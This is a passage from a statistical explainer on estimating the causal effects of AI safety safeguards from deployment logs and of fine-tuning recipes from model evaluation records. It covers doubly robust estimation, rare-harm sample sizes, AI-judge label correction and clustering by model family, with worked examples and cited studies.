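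Users also adapt to a new model by bringing it different requests, which old logs can't contain. This shift was modest between GPT-5-series models, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a large change in capability. To measure such effects, a provider has to randomise whole accounts and keep each on its assigned configuration long enough for users' habits to change.

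## What is different when the configurations are safety interventions?

No published study appears to compare several safety measures, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, using non-randomised deployment logs. The closest is *RAW* (2026), which estimates the effect of a refusal in a deployed chatbot. A language model's output is normally sampled partly at random, so the same prompt can get an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another. *RAW* pairs conversations whose opening messages are nearly identical but whose responses differ, and also runs cross-fitted AIPW on the full log. The sampling provides random assignment between refusing and answering under one fixed model, but not between different safeguards. Prompts that the model always refuses also have no answered conversations to compare with.

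Studies of ordinary software offer a partial substitute. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) checked its observational estimates against an experiment. Careful analyses recovered the experimental effects, but some ways of applying doubly robust methods left estimates as biased as the raw averages.

Developers usually don't use logs for their own safety comparisons. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to give safe, partial help. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts four times. The model trained to give partial help was safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. This is a form of replay, so it avoids the assignment problem but doesn't show what users did next. A simple before-and-after comparison from a rollout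 would lack the common set of prompts.

Before-and-after figures often include the effects of other changes made alongside the intervention. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) tested two guardrails for AI agents in commerce. The guarded and unguarded versions had also differed in their scaffold (the code and prompts around the model). With the smallest model, the guardrails seemed to raise buyers' welfare by 87.4 points, but the gain was only 7.2 when both versions used the same scaffold. With the middle-sized model, an apparent gain of 35.0 became a loss of 13.9. The paper doesn't conclude that guardrails reduce welfare, because the results differed between models and each test used a single generation per buyer profile.

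### Three safeguards make eight configurations

Providers usually combine several safeguards. If safety fine-tuning, an input filter and an output filter can each be on or off, there are eight configurations. An analyst can treat them as eight arms and estimate a target mean for each with AIPW. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate a baseline, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. This approach also has eight quantities to estimate, so it needs less data only if the analyst assumes that some interactions are zero.

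Suppose the eight configurations handle equal random shares of traffic and outcomes are equally noisy under all of them. For the same standard error, the log sizes compare as follows:

| Quantity | Relative log size |
|---|---|
| Effect of one safeguard, averaged over the settings of the other two | 1 |
| Effect of one safeguard with the other two fixed | 4 |
| Interaction of two safeguards, averaged over the third | 4 |
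| Interaction of all three | 16 |

Safeguards that catch the same harm will nearly always interact, so their effects can't simply be added. Suppose the harm rate is 4% with no filter and 2% with either filter alone. Adding the two effects gives a predicted rate of 0% with both filters. The actual rate would be 1% if each filter independently stops half of the harm, or 2% if both stop the same responses. An analyst can't tell which rate is right from a log that never includes both filters together.

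*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test on fixed benchmark prompts. An input filter cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A third configuration added an output filter, but none used the output filter alone. Only 17 of 720 harmful prompts got an answer with the input filter on, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the output filter would work without it.

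Xiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Double machine learning to estimate the effects of multiple treatments*, propose a way to estimate main effects and interactions directly. For two treatments, their model is

$$Y=\theta_1A_1+\theta_2A_2+\theta_3A_1A_2+g(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ can be any function of the covariates. Machine-learning models predict the outcome, each treatment and the product $A_1A_2$ from the covariates, with cross-fitting. The analyst subtracts these predictions and regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatments and their product.

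Their simulation had ten covariates, one yes-or-no treatment and one continuous treatment. These are the biases with five-fold cross-fitting:

| Learning method | First treatment (true effect 5) | Second treatment (true effect 15) | Interaction (true effect 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Boosted trees | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
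| Neural network | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

The interaction has the largest bias in every row, perhaps because the product of the two treatments is harder to predict than either treatment alone. The largest bias is still only about 5% of the true effect.

The simulation suited the model because each effect was the same whatever the covariates. Safeguards, by contrast, have most of their effect on sensitive requests. In the running example, with indicators for configurations 1 and 2 as the treatments, this method amounts to the single regression discussed earlier. It would therefore estimate the effect of safety fine-tuning as −0.43 points instead of −1.6, however much data there was. To avoid this, an analyst would have to let the effects vary with the covariates or go back to separate arms.

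Xiang and colleagues' second method does use separate arms and is a form of cross-fitted AIPW. In 200 simulated datasets of 1,000 people with three arms, it had less bias than IPW or matching in every comparison. IPW and matching had no outcome model, which probably explains much of the difference.

Treating each combination of interventions as a separate arm requires enough data on every combination. Xiang and colleagues applied their method to 2,455 people with HIV, who took one of three antiretroviral regimens, with or without the drug tenofovir and with or without blood-pressure medication. Of the twelve possible combinations, one had only three people and another had eleven, so they did not estimate any interactions involving blood-pressure medication. A provider that always switches on two safeguards together would have the same problem, because it would have no data on either safeguard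 alone.

### Rare harm needs very large logs

The running example has harm rates of a few per cent, but serious harm may be far rarer. Suppose one configuration does harm on 0.1% of requests and another on 0.05%. With random assignment, the number of requests each configuration needs for an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.001\times0.999+0.0005\times0.9995)}{(0.001-0.0005)^2}\approx 47{,}000.$$

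That many requests would produce about 47 harmful responses under one configuration and 24 under the other. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons raises the requirement to about 63,000 requests.

Non-random routing further increases the number of requests needed. Dividing every harm rate in the running example by 48 gives configuration 0 a rate of 0.1% and configuration 2 a rate of 0.05%. With the example's routing and correct models, AIPW needs about 317,000 logged requests to distinguish the two rates, compared with 141,000 if requests were randomly assigned to the three configurations in equal shares. In the log of 317,000, configuration 0 would handle about 6,300 sensitive requests and do harm on about 26 of them. Those 26 responses would account for more than 80% of its estimated harm rate.

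The usual formulas are also unreliable with so few events. If a configuration does no harm in 3,000 requests, its estimated margin of error is zero, although a configuration with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 5% chance of the same result. A linear outcome model, which Xu and Tan's full guarantee requires, can easily predict negative rates.

Hu and Gu (2020), in *Estimation of causal effects of multiple treatments in healthcare database studies*, simulated data modelled on lung-cancer surgery, with three treatments, ten confounders and rare complications (about 2–3%). They compared IPW with a regression of the outcome on the treatment and a flexible curve in the propensity scores. They also compared it with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), an outcome model that adds up many small decision trees. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for the difference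 between the first two treatments.

| People (ratio of the three groups) | IPW, multinomial model | IPW, boosted trees | Curve in the propensity scores | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (1:1:1) | 3.44 | 2.47 | 1.81 | 1.15 |
| 4,000 (1:4:3) | 2.74 | 1.70 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| 9,500 (1:10:8) | 2.27 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

BART was the most accurate, but the true differences in the first two rows were only 0.88 and 0.86 points. Always reporting no difference would have given a smaller error than any of these methods. The first group had 500 people in every row, so it had only about 10–15 complications. Even a randomised comparison with groups of these sizes would typically be off by 0.7–1.0 points.

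When outcomes were more common, IPW improved and BART's lead over the propensity-score curve shrank. When overlap was weak, discarding the 7% of people with the most uncertain BART predictions reduced BART's bias considerably, but it also changed the population being studied. Hu and Gu tested neither AIPW nor balancing weights, and their outcomes were 20 to 60 times as common as the harms in the calculation above. Their results give more reason for caution about IPW when harms are rare than for choosing BART.

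### When a risk score triggers the safeguard

Many safeguards switch on when a classifier flags a request as dangerous, so they handle the requests that were already most likely to lead to harm. Doctors create the same problem when they give a strong drug to the sickest patients.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and the system applies the output filter to requests that score 0.5 or above. Logging the score removes the confounding, but this fixed rule leaves no overlap at any score.

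The provider can still compare requests just below and just above the threshold, because requests scoring 0.49 and 0.51 should be almost alike. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If 1% of a million requests score close to 0.5, half of them on each side, and harm is 3% just below the threshold and 1.5% just above, the filter reduces harm there by 1.5 ± 0.6 percentage points. If the harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the provider would need a log of about 9.4 million requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The design doesn't measure the filter's effect on requests scoring 0.95, where the filter matters most.

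The provider can learn more by adding some randomness to the rule without removing protection from dangerous requests. Below the threshold, it can apply the filter to a random share of requests to measure how much harm the filter prevents there and how many harmless responses it blocks. Above the threshold, it can choose at random between two safeguards.

The system should then log the probability it used. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) reports that technology firms don't routinely do this, partly because calculating probabilities takes a lot of computation when a recommender chooses from a huge catalogue. That difficulty hardly arises when a system chooses between a handful of safeguards.

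### Filters change what the log shows

A safeguard can change which outcomes are recorded as well as how much harm occurs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses have an average user rating of 4 and the other 50 each have a rating of 1, for an overall average of 3.85. A filter that blocks those 50 raises the average to 4 without improving any response, because users can't rate responses they don't see. Adjusting for covariates doesn't fix this. The analyst needs an outcome that exists for every request, such as whether the user received a harmful response or whether they got the help they wanted. If the response was blocked, both outcomes are recorded as "no".

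Monitoring causes the opposite distortion. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful under each of two configurations. If user reports reveal a fifth of the harmful responses under one and a monitor reveals four fifths under the other, the log shows harm rates of 0.4% and 1.6%. The monitored configuration appears four times as harmful because more of its harmful responses are detected.

Requests also affect one another. Suppose 100 people each send one sensitive request. Configuration 0 does harm on 20 of them. The output filter lets 10 harmful responses through and blocks 50 requests, and everyone it blocks tries once more:

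| Where the first request goes | Where the second goes | Harmful responses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 0 | No second request | 20 |
| Output filter | Output filter | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Output filter | Configuration 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The filter's harm rate per request is 10% in both of its rows, half that of configuration 0. But per person, the filter prevents only a quarter of the harm in the second row and none in the third, where the harm that followed a block is logged under configuration 0.

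The natural remedy is again to assign configurations to whole accounts and count all the harm each account experiences over, say, a month. This reduces precision, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. With 20 requests per account and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the number of requests needed per configuration rises from 47,000 to about 92,000. Account-level assignment doesn't help if people have several accounts or learn from one another.

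In an existing log, an account's history may depend on earlier safeguards. For example, if blocked requests raise an account's risk score, the score is partly a result of the last assignment and also influences the next one. Leaving the score out causes confounding, but adjusting for it as an ordinary covariate can remove part of the safeguard's long-run effect. Methods for sequences of treatments handle this by weighting each history by the inverse of the product of its assignment probabilities. These weights grow quickly. After five assignments with a probability of 30% each, an account has a weight of about 410.

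### Outcomes graded by an AI judge

All the calculations so far assume that we know which responses did harm. In practice, an AI judge often grades every response and people check a small sample. Even simple automatic grading makes mistakes. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a keyword detector recorded three refusals of harmless prompts when no filter was in use, but one was a helpful answer about pineapples joining political parties.

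Unchecked responses are a missing-data problem, so AIPW applies again, with "a person labelled this response" taking the place of "configuration $a$ handled this request". Let $S$ be the judge's grade, $R$ equal 1 if a person labelled the response, and $\pi$ be the probability of labelling it. The estimated harm rate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\nu(S_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\{Y_i-\hat\nu(S_i)\}\right],$$

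where $\hat\nu(S)$ predicts the human label from the judge's grade. The provider decides which responses people check, so it knows $\pi$, and the correction works in large samples however bad the judge is.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimator with its main alternatives. The Rogan–Gladen correction, from medical testing, estimates the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it passes), then solves for the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from its average grade. PPI++ also scales the judge's contribution to reduce noise.

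For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues proved that AIPW and a well-tuned PPI++ are equally precise in large samples. They also proved that both are at least as precise as PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as AIPW intervals.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using three pairs of models and human labels for a random 10% of the votes. In some cases, the judges' uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. AIPW and PPI++ had close to 90% coverage, with intervals 0.27–0.30 wide, compared with 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the usual formula applied to the 41–49 human labels per pair alone would give an interval about 0.24–0.26 wide, so the corrections made these judges safe to use, but the judges added no precision.

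Rare harm makes this worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its 1,089 flags are then false alarms. With 2,089 human labels, it matters a great deal where they go:

| Which responses people label | Use of the judge | Standard error of the estimated 100 harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,089 at random | None | 68 |
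| 2,089 at random | Correction by AIPW | 66 |
| All 1,089 flagged and 1,000 of the rest | Deciding what to label | 31 |

Here the judge is much more useful for choosing which responses people should check than for predicting the labels they would give. The formula still works when the judge is used this way, as long as $\pi_i$ is the actual probability that a response is selected for checking, which is 1 for a flagged response and about 1% for the others. Chen and colleagues suggest an extension of this kind, in which labelling can depend on the judge's grade and the covariates.

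### When the judge treats configurations differently

Comparing configurations is harder than grading one, because a safeguard changes how responses read and may therefore change the judge's error rates. Suppose two configurations each give harmful responses to 4% of requests. The judge flags 80% of the harmful responses from both, but it also flags 1% of the harmless responses from the first and 3% from the second. The measured harm rates are then 4.2% and 6.1%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to both with the judge's error rates on the first configuration gives 4.0% and 6.4%, which makes the false difference larger.

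Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from sharing a correction is inversely proportional to Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), so it grows as the judge gets worse. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 when grading one model and 0.38 when grading another. In one of the two subject areas Fiedler tested, a shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking $J$ separately for each model. This requires human labels for every configuration, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling.

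### When the labels aren't a random sample

Human labels may also be unrepresentative, because crowdworkers differ from a chatbot's users and some decline to rate disturbing content. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) handles both problems with an AIPW-type estimator. One model predicts human ratings from the content, the rater's characteristics and the grade of an AI judge told to answer as someone with those characteristics would. A second model supplies weights that make the completed ratings resemble the target population. The confidence interval is valid under the same condition on the product of the two models' errors as for cross-fitted AIPW.

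They tested the estimator on fully simulated data, on real conversations from the PRISM dataset with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones, and on the DICES dataset, where people had rated how harmful 300 conversations were. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals. RePPI is a version of PPI that learns how the judge's grades relate to human ratings.

| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
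|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate fitted models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI were bound to perform poorly here because they assume that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a rating exists has nothing to do with the rater or the content. The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because it shows that learning the weights directly, an approach closely related to balancing weights, worked much better than multiplying and dividing fitted probabilities when the covariates came from text. But Guerdan and colleagues created the sampling bias themselves, and their theory assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. They also estimate one system's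 average rating rather than comparing several systems.

For a log with several configurations, the two kinds of missing data combine. The score for configuration $a$ becomes

$$\hat m_a(X)+\frac{1\{A=a\}}{\hat e_a(X)}\left[\hat\nu_a(X,S)-\hat m_a(X)+\frac{R}{\pi}\{Y-\hat\nu_a(X,S)\}\right],$$

where $\hat\nu_a(X,S)$ predicts the human label from the covariates and the judge's grade, separately for each configuration. If the provider set $\pi$, the estimate is still doubly robust in the assignment and outcome models, even with a poor judge. But the weights multiply. When configuration 0 handles a sensitive request, which had a 10% chance of going there, and people label 1% of responses, that label has a weight of 1,000. If people label every response the judge flags, the weight of a flagged one falls to 10.

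## Can training choices be compared in the same way?

A developer may also want to know which training recipe gives the least harmful model. The data are then evaluation records, which list each finished model's benchmark scores and what is known about its training. The formulas for AIPW and balancing weights still apply, with recipes in place of configurations. But each unit is now a trained model rather than a request, so the sample shrinks from thousands or millions to tens or hundreds.

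*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a training choice as the expected outcome of a recipe with the change minus that of the same recipe without it. Recipes don't always fall into a few distinct types, since a data mixture can have thousands of components. Frauen and colleagues, who argue generally for causal methods in AI development, suggest treating the mixture's proportions as a continuous treatment.

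### More test questions don't add models

Suppose 30 models used one fine-tuning recipe and 30 used another. Harm rates average about 5% in both groups, but the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points because the models differ in other ways too. Each model answers its own random sample of test prompts. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the difference between the recipes.

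| Prompts per model | Counting every response as independent | Counting models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.35 points | ±1.07 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.03 points | ±1.01 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely narrows the correct margin of error. The extra prompts give more precise measurements of the same 60 models, but the developer wants to know how the recipes would perform on other models.

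The variation between real models can be large. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to adjust scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for training compute, release period and developer. Among models from ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile of adjusted scores used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By their estimates, that is equivalent to the gap between scores of about 35% and 65%. With that much variation, comparing 30 models with 30 others would give a margin of error of about ±6 points, even if recipes were assigned at random.

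### Ninety models, three recipes and five covariates

Now suppose there are 90 models, 30 trained with each of three recipes. The five covariates are the size, training compute, release date and initial benchmark score of the base model (the pretrained model that the developer fine-tuned), and the developer's budget.

| | Covariates only | With squares and two-way interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, including the constant | 6 | 21 |
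| Coefficients in the assignment model | 12 | 42 |
| Coefficients in each recipe's outcome model | 6 | 21 |
| Chance that exact, non-negative balancing weights exist for one recipe | Nearly 100% | About 3% |

With five-fold cross-fitting, each outcome model would be fitted to only about 24 models. That number is workable for 6 coefficients but far too small for 21 without a heavy regularisation penalty.

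The last row is optimistic, because it assumes random assignment and treats the terms as unrelated, symmetrically distributed covariates. Exact weights exist only if a recipe's 30 models surround the target average. In 20 dimensions, the chance of that equals the chance of getting at least 20 heads in 29 coin tosses.

So AIPW and balancing are feasible here only with a short list of terms, which risks leaving out an important interaction. The rule of thumb of 60 to 80 observations per confounder in each group would require 900 to 1,200 models. Approximate balancing or a lasso would still produce an estimate, but the usual confidence intervals rely on large samples.

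The analyst might also want to adjust for the base model itself, since its size and score don't describe it fully. With 15 base models, that adds 14 terms. If developers used only one recipe on each base model, overlap fails completely.

### Standard errors by model family

Models fine-tuned from the same base share its strengths and faults, so they aren't independent observations. Suppose the 90 models form 15 families of six, and the outcomes of two models in a family have a correlation of 0.5 once the recipe is fixed. With 1,000 prompts per model, the margins for the difference between two recipes are:

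| How the recipes are spread | Treating models as independent | By family |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe per family | ±1.1 points | ±2.4 points |
| Two models of each recipe in every family | ±1.1 points | ±0.8 points |

In the first row, the shared base multiplies the variance by 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so 30 models give about as much information as nine independent ones. Each recipe also has only five families, so the interval needs a multiplier of 2.31 instead of 1.96. In the second row, the analyst compares recipes within each family, so the influence of the base model cancels if the difference between recipes is the same in every family. If the difference varies, the margin is wider, and a standard error calculated from the 15 family differences will reflect that.

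A correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer is high but plausible. In the samples that Mertens and colleagues examined, the developer explained 14–34% of the variation in scores and model-specific factors explained 32–47%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 after adjusting for compute and release period.

For AIPW, the analyst first computes each model's score $\hat\varphi_i$ as before, then adds up the deviations within each family $g$:

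$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat\mu)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_g\Big\{\sum_{i\in g}(\hat\varphi_i-\hat\mu)\Big\}^2.$$

For a comparison of two recipes, the difference between a model's two scores replaces $\hat\varphi_i$, and the estimated difference replaces $\hat\mu$. Models from the same family should stay together in cross-fitting and in any bootstrap. With 15 families, all of these calculations are only approximate. If one developer built several of the base models from similar data, there are even fewer independent groups.

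### Developers choose recipes for a reason

Unconfoundedness is also harder to defend for recipes than for an automatic router. Developers pick a recipe because they expect it to work on their model, often after unpublished trials. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of researchers who choose Qwen over Llama base models for mathematical work because they expect larger gains. They consider it hard to justify assuming that such choices don't happen.

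Release date is another confounder. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data tuned to resemble benchmark tasks, and König and colleagues point to evidence that such tuning has increased. A regression that attributes the whole improvement to architecture would therefore be wrong. The same problem affects Mertens and colleagues' estimate that shared technical progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over the years they studied, because their period effects would include any general shift towards benchmark-like data.

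Records of released models also leave out failed training attempts. Suppose two recipes are equally good, and harm rates vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each team using the first recipe trains five versions and releases the safest, while each team using the second releases its first attempt, the first recipe will look about 2.3 points safer. Covariates that describe only the released models can't correct this bias.

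### What studies of existing models have found

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, catalogued 92 open pretrained models and trained a tree-based model to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Including architecture and data composition as predictors, alongside model size and number of training tokens, reduced prediction error by 3–28%. Models with 15–25% code in their training data seemed to best balance performance on programming and language tasks. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

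These are associations. If well-funded developers tended to use 20% code, the predictor could attribute the benefits of their other choices to the code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims need experiments. They report p-values as low as $10^{-22}$ for the improvement in prediction, but these come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. The p-values are evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on the seed, but not that it would hold for a different set of models.

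Many developers don't publish their data mixture, so Liu and colleagues also estimated it by having each model generate text and classifying that text. Where they could check the estimates against the real training data, the correlation was 0.92 for the share of web text but only 0.37 for books. An analyst shouldn't treat these estimates as ordinary covariates, because the finished model's output can reflect every choice made in building it.

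Jin and colleagues started with 4,576 models on a public leaderboard and identified the base model of 3,360 of them. They treated the base model as a common cause of all the benchmark scores. They mainly wanted to find a causal order among abilities, and in four base models they found one that runs from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics. The first of these factors changed when they added two more base models.

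They also estimated the average effect of fine-tuning, using an outcome model that adjusts for the base model's pretraining compute:

| Benchmark | Estimated effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | +13.9 points |
| MATH Level 5 | +3.7 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | +1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (general reasoning) | −0.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | −2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −4.4 |

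Compute only partly describes a base model, since two models trained with the same compute can differ in data and design. Each base model also has only one version without fine-tuning, so thousands of fine-tuned variants don't provide as many comparisons.

None of these three studies uses AIPW or balancing weights. Mertens and colleagues use ordinary regression, Liu and colleagues use prediction, and Jin and colleagues leave matching and doubly robust estimation to future work.

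### Checking the estimates with controlled runs

Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training small models of 460 million parameters, changing only the data mixture. Lower loss is better:

| Share of code | Loss on writing code (HumanEval) | Loss on predicting a passage's last word (Lambada) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 |

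Raising the share of code improved programming performance up to about 25% and slightly hurt language prediction, as the observational analysis had suggested. That analysis also put the best share for language tasks alone at around 8%, but the lowest share in these results is 10%, so they don't test that estimate directly.

The check on web text was less conclusive. As the share of web text rose from 30% to 90%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% to 28.0%, or about seven of 817 questions. The model trained on 50% web text did best on a loss-based measure. Liu and colleagues report one result per mixture, so it is unclear how much results would vary between runs.

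Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval to see whether learning to follow instructions also improves mathematics. The table compares the change in their MATH scores with the average change among the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, excluding those specialised in mathematics.

| Base model | Leaderboard models | Controlled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +6 points | 0 |
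| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +26 | +3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +4 | −1 |

The controlled gains average less than 2 points, compared with more than 11 on the leaderboard, though Jin and colleagues regard both columns as evidence of a substantial improvement. The two treatments differ, because a developer's instruction tuning usually covers much more than the narrow formatting tasks in IFEval. Even so, the controlled runs suggest that most of the leaderboard gain comes from something other than learning to follow formatting instructions.

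Controlled training runs can compare recipes using far fewer models. Suppose repeated runs of one recipe on one base model give harm rates with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer tests each resulting model on enough prompts to make noise from the questions negligible. Five runs of each of two recipes would then estimate the difference to within ±0.7 points, without confounding. That is slightly more precise than the best case with 90 existing models.

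However, developers can usually repeat training runs only at small scale. König and colleagues explain that such runs measure a causal effect, but perhaps not the effect on a large model. They cite a case where small runs accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters using a thousandth of the compute, and other work in which small models stopped being a reliable guide to data selection once other training settings changed. Only additional runs at larger scale can show whether a result still holds.

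Replacing one kind of training with another that takes less compute can also mislead. Researchers often study privacy by fine-tuning a model on several passes through private data, although pretraining typically uses each example once. König and colleagues conclude that this method tends to overestimate how much a model leaks.

### When existing records still help

The most promising case is a single base model with many fine-tuned variants. The leaderboard that Jin and colleagues used has 332 variants of Qwen2.5-14B, and comparing recipes within that group removes every difference in pretraining. If the records also include developers' reasons for choosing each recipe, AIPW or balancing weights with a short list of covariates are reasonable. The variants still aren't all independent, because the "base model" listed on the leaderboard is usually a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, as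 Jin and colleagues note. An analyst should therefore group variants that share a fine-tuned parent.

The result would apply only to that base model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) describes controlled experiments that trained many base models on many datasets. The relationships between training data and benchmark scores were broadly similar across base models, but each model also had its own pattern.

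Existing records can also help identify which recipes to test in a controlled experiment, as they did for Liu and colleagues. A developer's internal records are better suited to this than a public leaderboard because they can include abandoned runs and the reasons for each choice. When several recipes look equally promising, the developer can pick one at random for each new run and record the probabilities, as a router can for requests.
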